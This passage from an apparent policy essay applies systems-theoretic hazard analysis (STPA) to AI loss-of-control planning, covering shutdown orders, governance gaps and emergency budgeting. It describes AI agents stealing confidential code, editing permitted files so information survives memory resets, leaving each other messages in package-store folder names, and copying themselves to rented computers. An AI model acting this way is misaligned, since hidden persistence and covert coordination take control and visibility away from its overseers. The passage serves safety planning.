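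Two other findings should be tested on a larger scale. The raters judged that governments would need to prepare almost all of the 13 capabilities in advance. They also rated 12 of the 13 as necessary in some loss-of-control scenarios. If they are right, a government with 11 of those 12 might still fail. These are informed guesses about events that no government has faced, and the researchers say they consider the specific ranking tentative.

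### Starting from who controls what

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method that engineers use in aviation, rail and car design. It starts from a diagram of who controls what, so it doesn't need a past accident. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a hypothetical company whose AI agent does research and might try to steal confidential code. The analysis has four stages:

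1. List the losses to avoid, such as stolen code, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an agent sending data outside the company.
2. Draw every person, team and program that controls something, with the orders each can give and the information each receives.
3. For each order, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.

In the third stage, the analyst checks four possibilities. The table shows them for an order to shut down an agent, along with the closest event at OpenAI in 2026.

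| How the order can be unsafe | Mylius's example | Closest event at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent steals data and the team leaves it running | On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The team shuts the agent down although it has stolen nothing | None known |
| It comes at the wrong time | The team delays after an attempted theft | OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended |
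| It lasts for the wrong time | The shutdown continues long after the team has fixed the problem | The opposite error: tests resumed on 7 July, and agents got online the next day |

Mylius suggests that the shutdown might be delayed because managers want urgent research finished, security staff lack the authority to overrule them, and everyone believes closer monitoring is enough. OpenAI has not said that such pressure influenced its decision in June.

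In another of Mylius's scenarios, which is closer to what happened, an agent makes small changes to files it is allowed to edit so that information survives when the company resets the agent's memory. Ten months after he published this, OpenAI's agents left one another messages in the folder names of a shared package store. The match is impressive because his analysis did not depend on any such incident. But his method generates dozens of possible failures, so one match is weak evidence that it can predict incidents. A fairer test would be to publish a list of possible failures now and compare it with the next ten incidents.

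STPA can also find dangers that a fault tree might miss, because harm can arise even when every part works as intended. For example, the package store kept files, as it was supposed to, but it also kept the agents' messages.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a typical AI developer, reconstructed from public documents. They could not find a named owner for four responsibilities, including the authority to pause a system and the duty to report incidents. The documents named someone who could widen a model's use but nobody who could narrow it. They published this in June 2026, and it was only after the July attack that OpenAI promised to define who may stop a test. A company may have owners for these duties without naming them publicly, so the finding is a reason to ask companies who the owners are, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

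The evidence that STPA prevents accidents is weaker than its long use suggests. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the people who made that judgement already knew about the incidents. Different analysts can also draw different diagrams of the same company. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) says there can be no evidence yet on whether its version of the method would work for AI far more capable than today's. That version also doesn't fully cover systems with several AI agents, which is a serious limitation after July.

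### Using incidents and scenarios together

A diagram drawn before May 2026 might well have shown OpenAI's agents as separate boxes with no lines between them, because the company intended them to work separately. The July attack showed that such a diagram would have omitted a connection between agents. Mylius recommends using incident reports in this way, to confirm or challenge the causes an analyst has proposed.

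Incidents can also replace some of the guesses in a capability rating. Raters have to judge whether a government could warn another country quickly without special preparation. OpenAI's Medicare warning took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, which gives them one measurement. A single case can't settle the rating, but it is better evidence than an opinion about how the process ought to work.

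An exercise can combine an invented attack with response conditions taken from a past incident. For example, a government rehearsing its response to a model copying itself to rented computers could take the opening event from an STPA scenario and the communication problems from the Medicare case. Mylius suggests that companies share their scenarios with governments for such exercises.

Planners can then test the scenarios against each new incident. If three of the next ten serious incidents resemble nothing in the collection, planners should look for what those three have in common and consider adding an axis. Mengesha and colleagues also want governments to revisit the collection at agreed points, because the US planning scenarios continued to shape official priorities long after the threats had changed.

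### Where the advice on spending conflicts

Some inexpensive steps are worth taking under either approach. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking that it can contact AI developers and allied regulators. The failures of 2026 support this advice.

A planner who works from past incidents and a government that prepares for the worst case would choose different expensive measures. The planner would pay for better-isolated tests, checks on contractors and stronger security at public agencies, because those weaknesses have already caused harm. The government would pay for the power to contain computing, models, deployment and infrastructure, which only the existential scenarios in the pilot required.

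Gruetzemacher goes further, arguing that a response plan would be useless if an AI system could put itself permanently beyond human control, so governments would have to invest beforehand in making that impossible. His proposals include manual shutdown controls for energy infrastructure, and hardware that stops autonomous systems from acting without cryptographic authorisation. He also wants more resilient supplies of food and medicine, so that leaders could shut down infrastructure in an emergency without causing a second disaster. These supplies would help in many emergencies, but no recorded AI incident would justify his other proposals.

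Incident data can't settle the disagreement, as another example with invented figures shows. Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive projects. Better security at public agencies would prevent $10 million of damage a year. An emergency system for stopping data centres would help only in a catastrophe that cost $1 trillion. The projects are equally valuable if the emergency system lowers the annual probability of that catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, because $1 trillion divided by 100,000 is $10 million. Nobody can tell from past incidents whether the real reduction would be ten times larger or ten times smaller. The UK's risk assessment would exclude a catastrophe with an annual probability below 1 in 100,000, even though preventing it could be worth almost as much as the security project.

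GAO's findings suggest that preparing for familiar incidents conflicts with preparing for unprecedented ones less than it seems to for response, but more for prevention. Most response capabilities are useful in many kinds of emergency, so a government can fund them first without predicting which emergencies will happen. It could then reserve a fixed share of the remaining budget for events without precedent. Otherwise, projects to prepare for those events would have to compete for funding every year with projects prompted by the latest incident, and they would usually lose. The size of the share is a political decision about how much to spend on protection that may never be needed.

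Within that reserve, it makes sense to start with measures that engineers can test. A government could ask one data centre to stop a harmless model at an agreed hour and time how long it takes. But a full-scale rehearsal of disconnecting a country's internet would cause much of the damage that makes disconnection a last resort.
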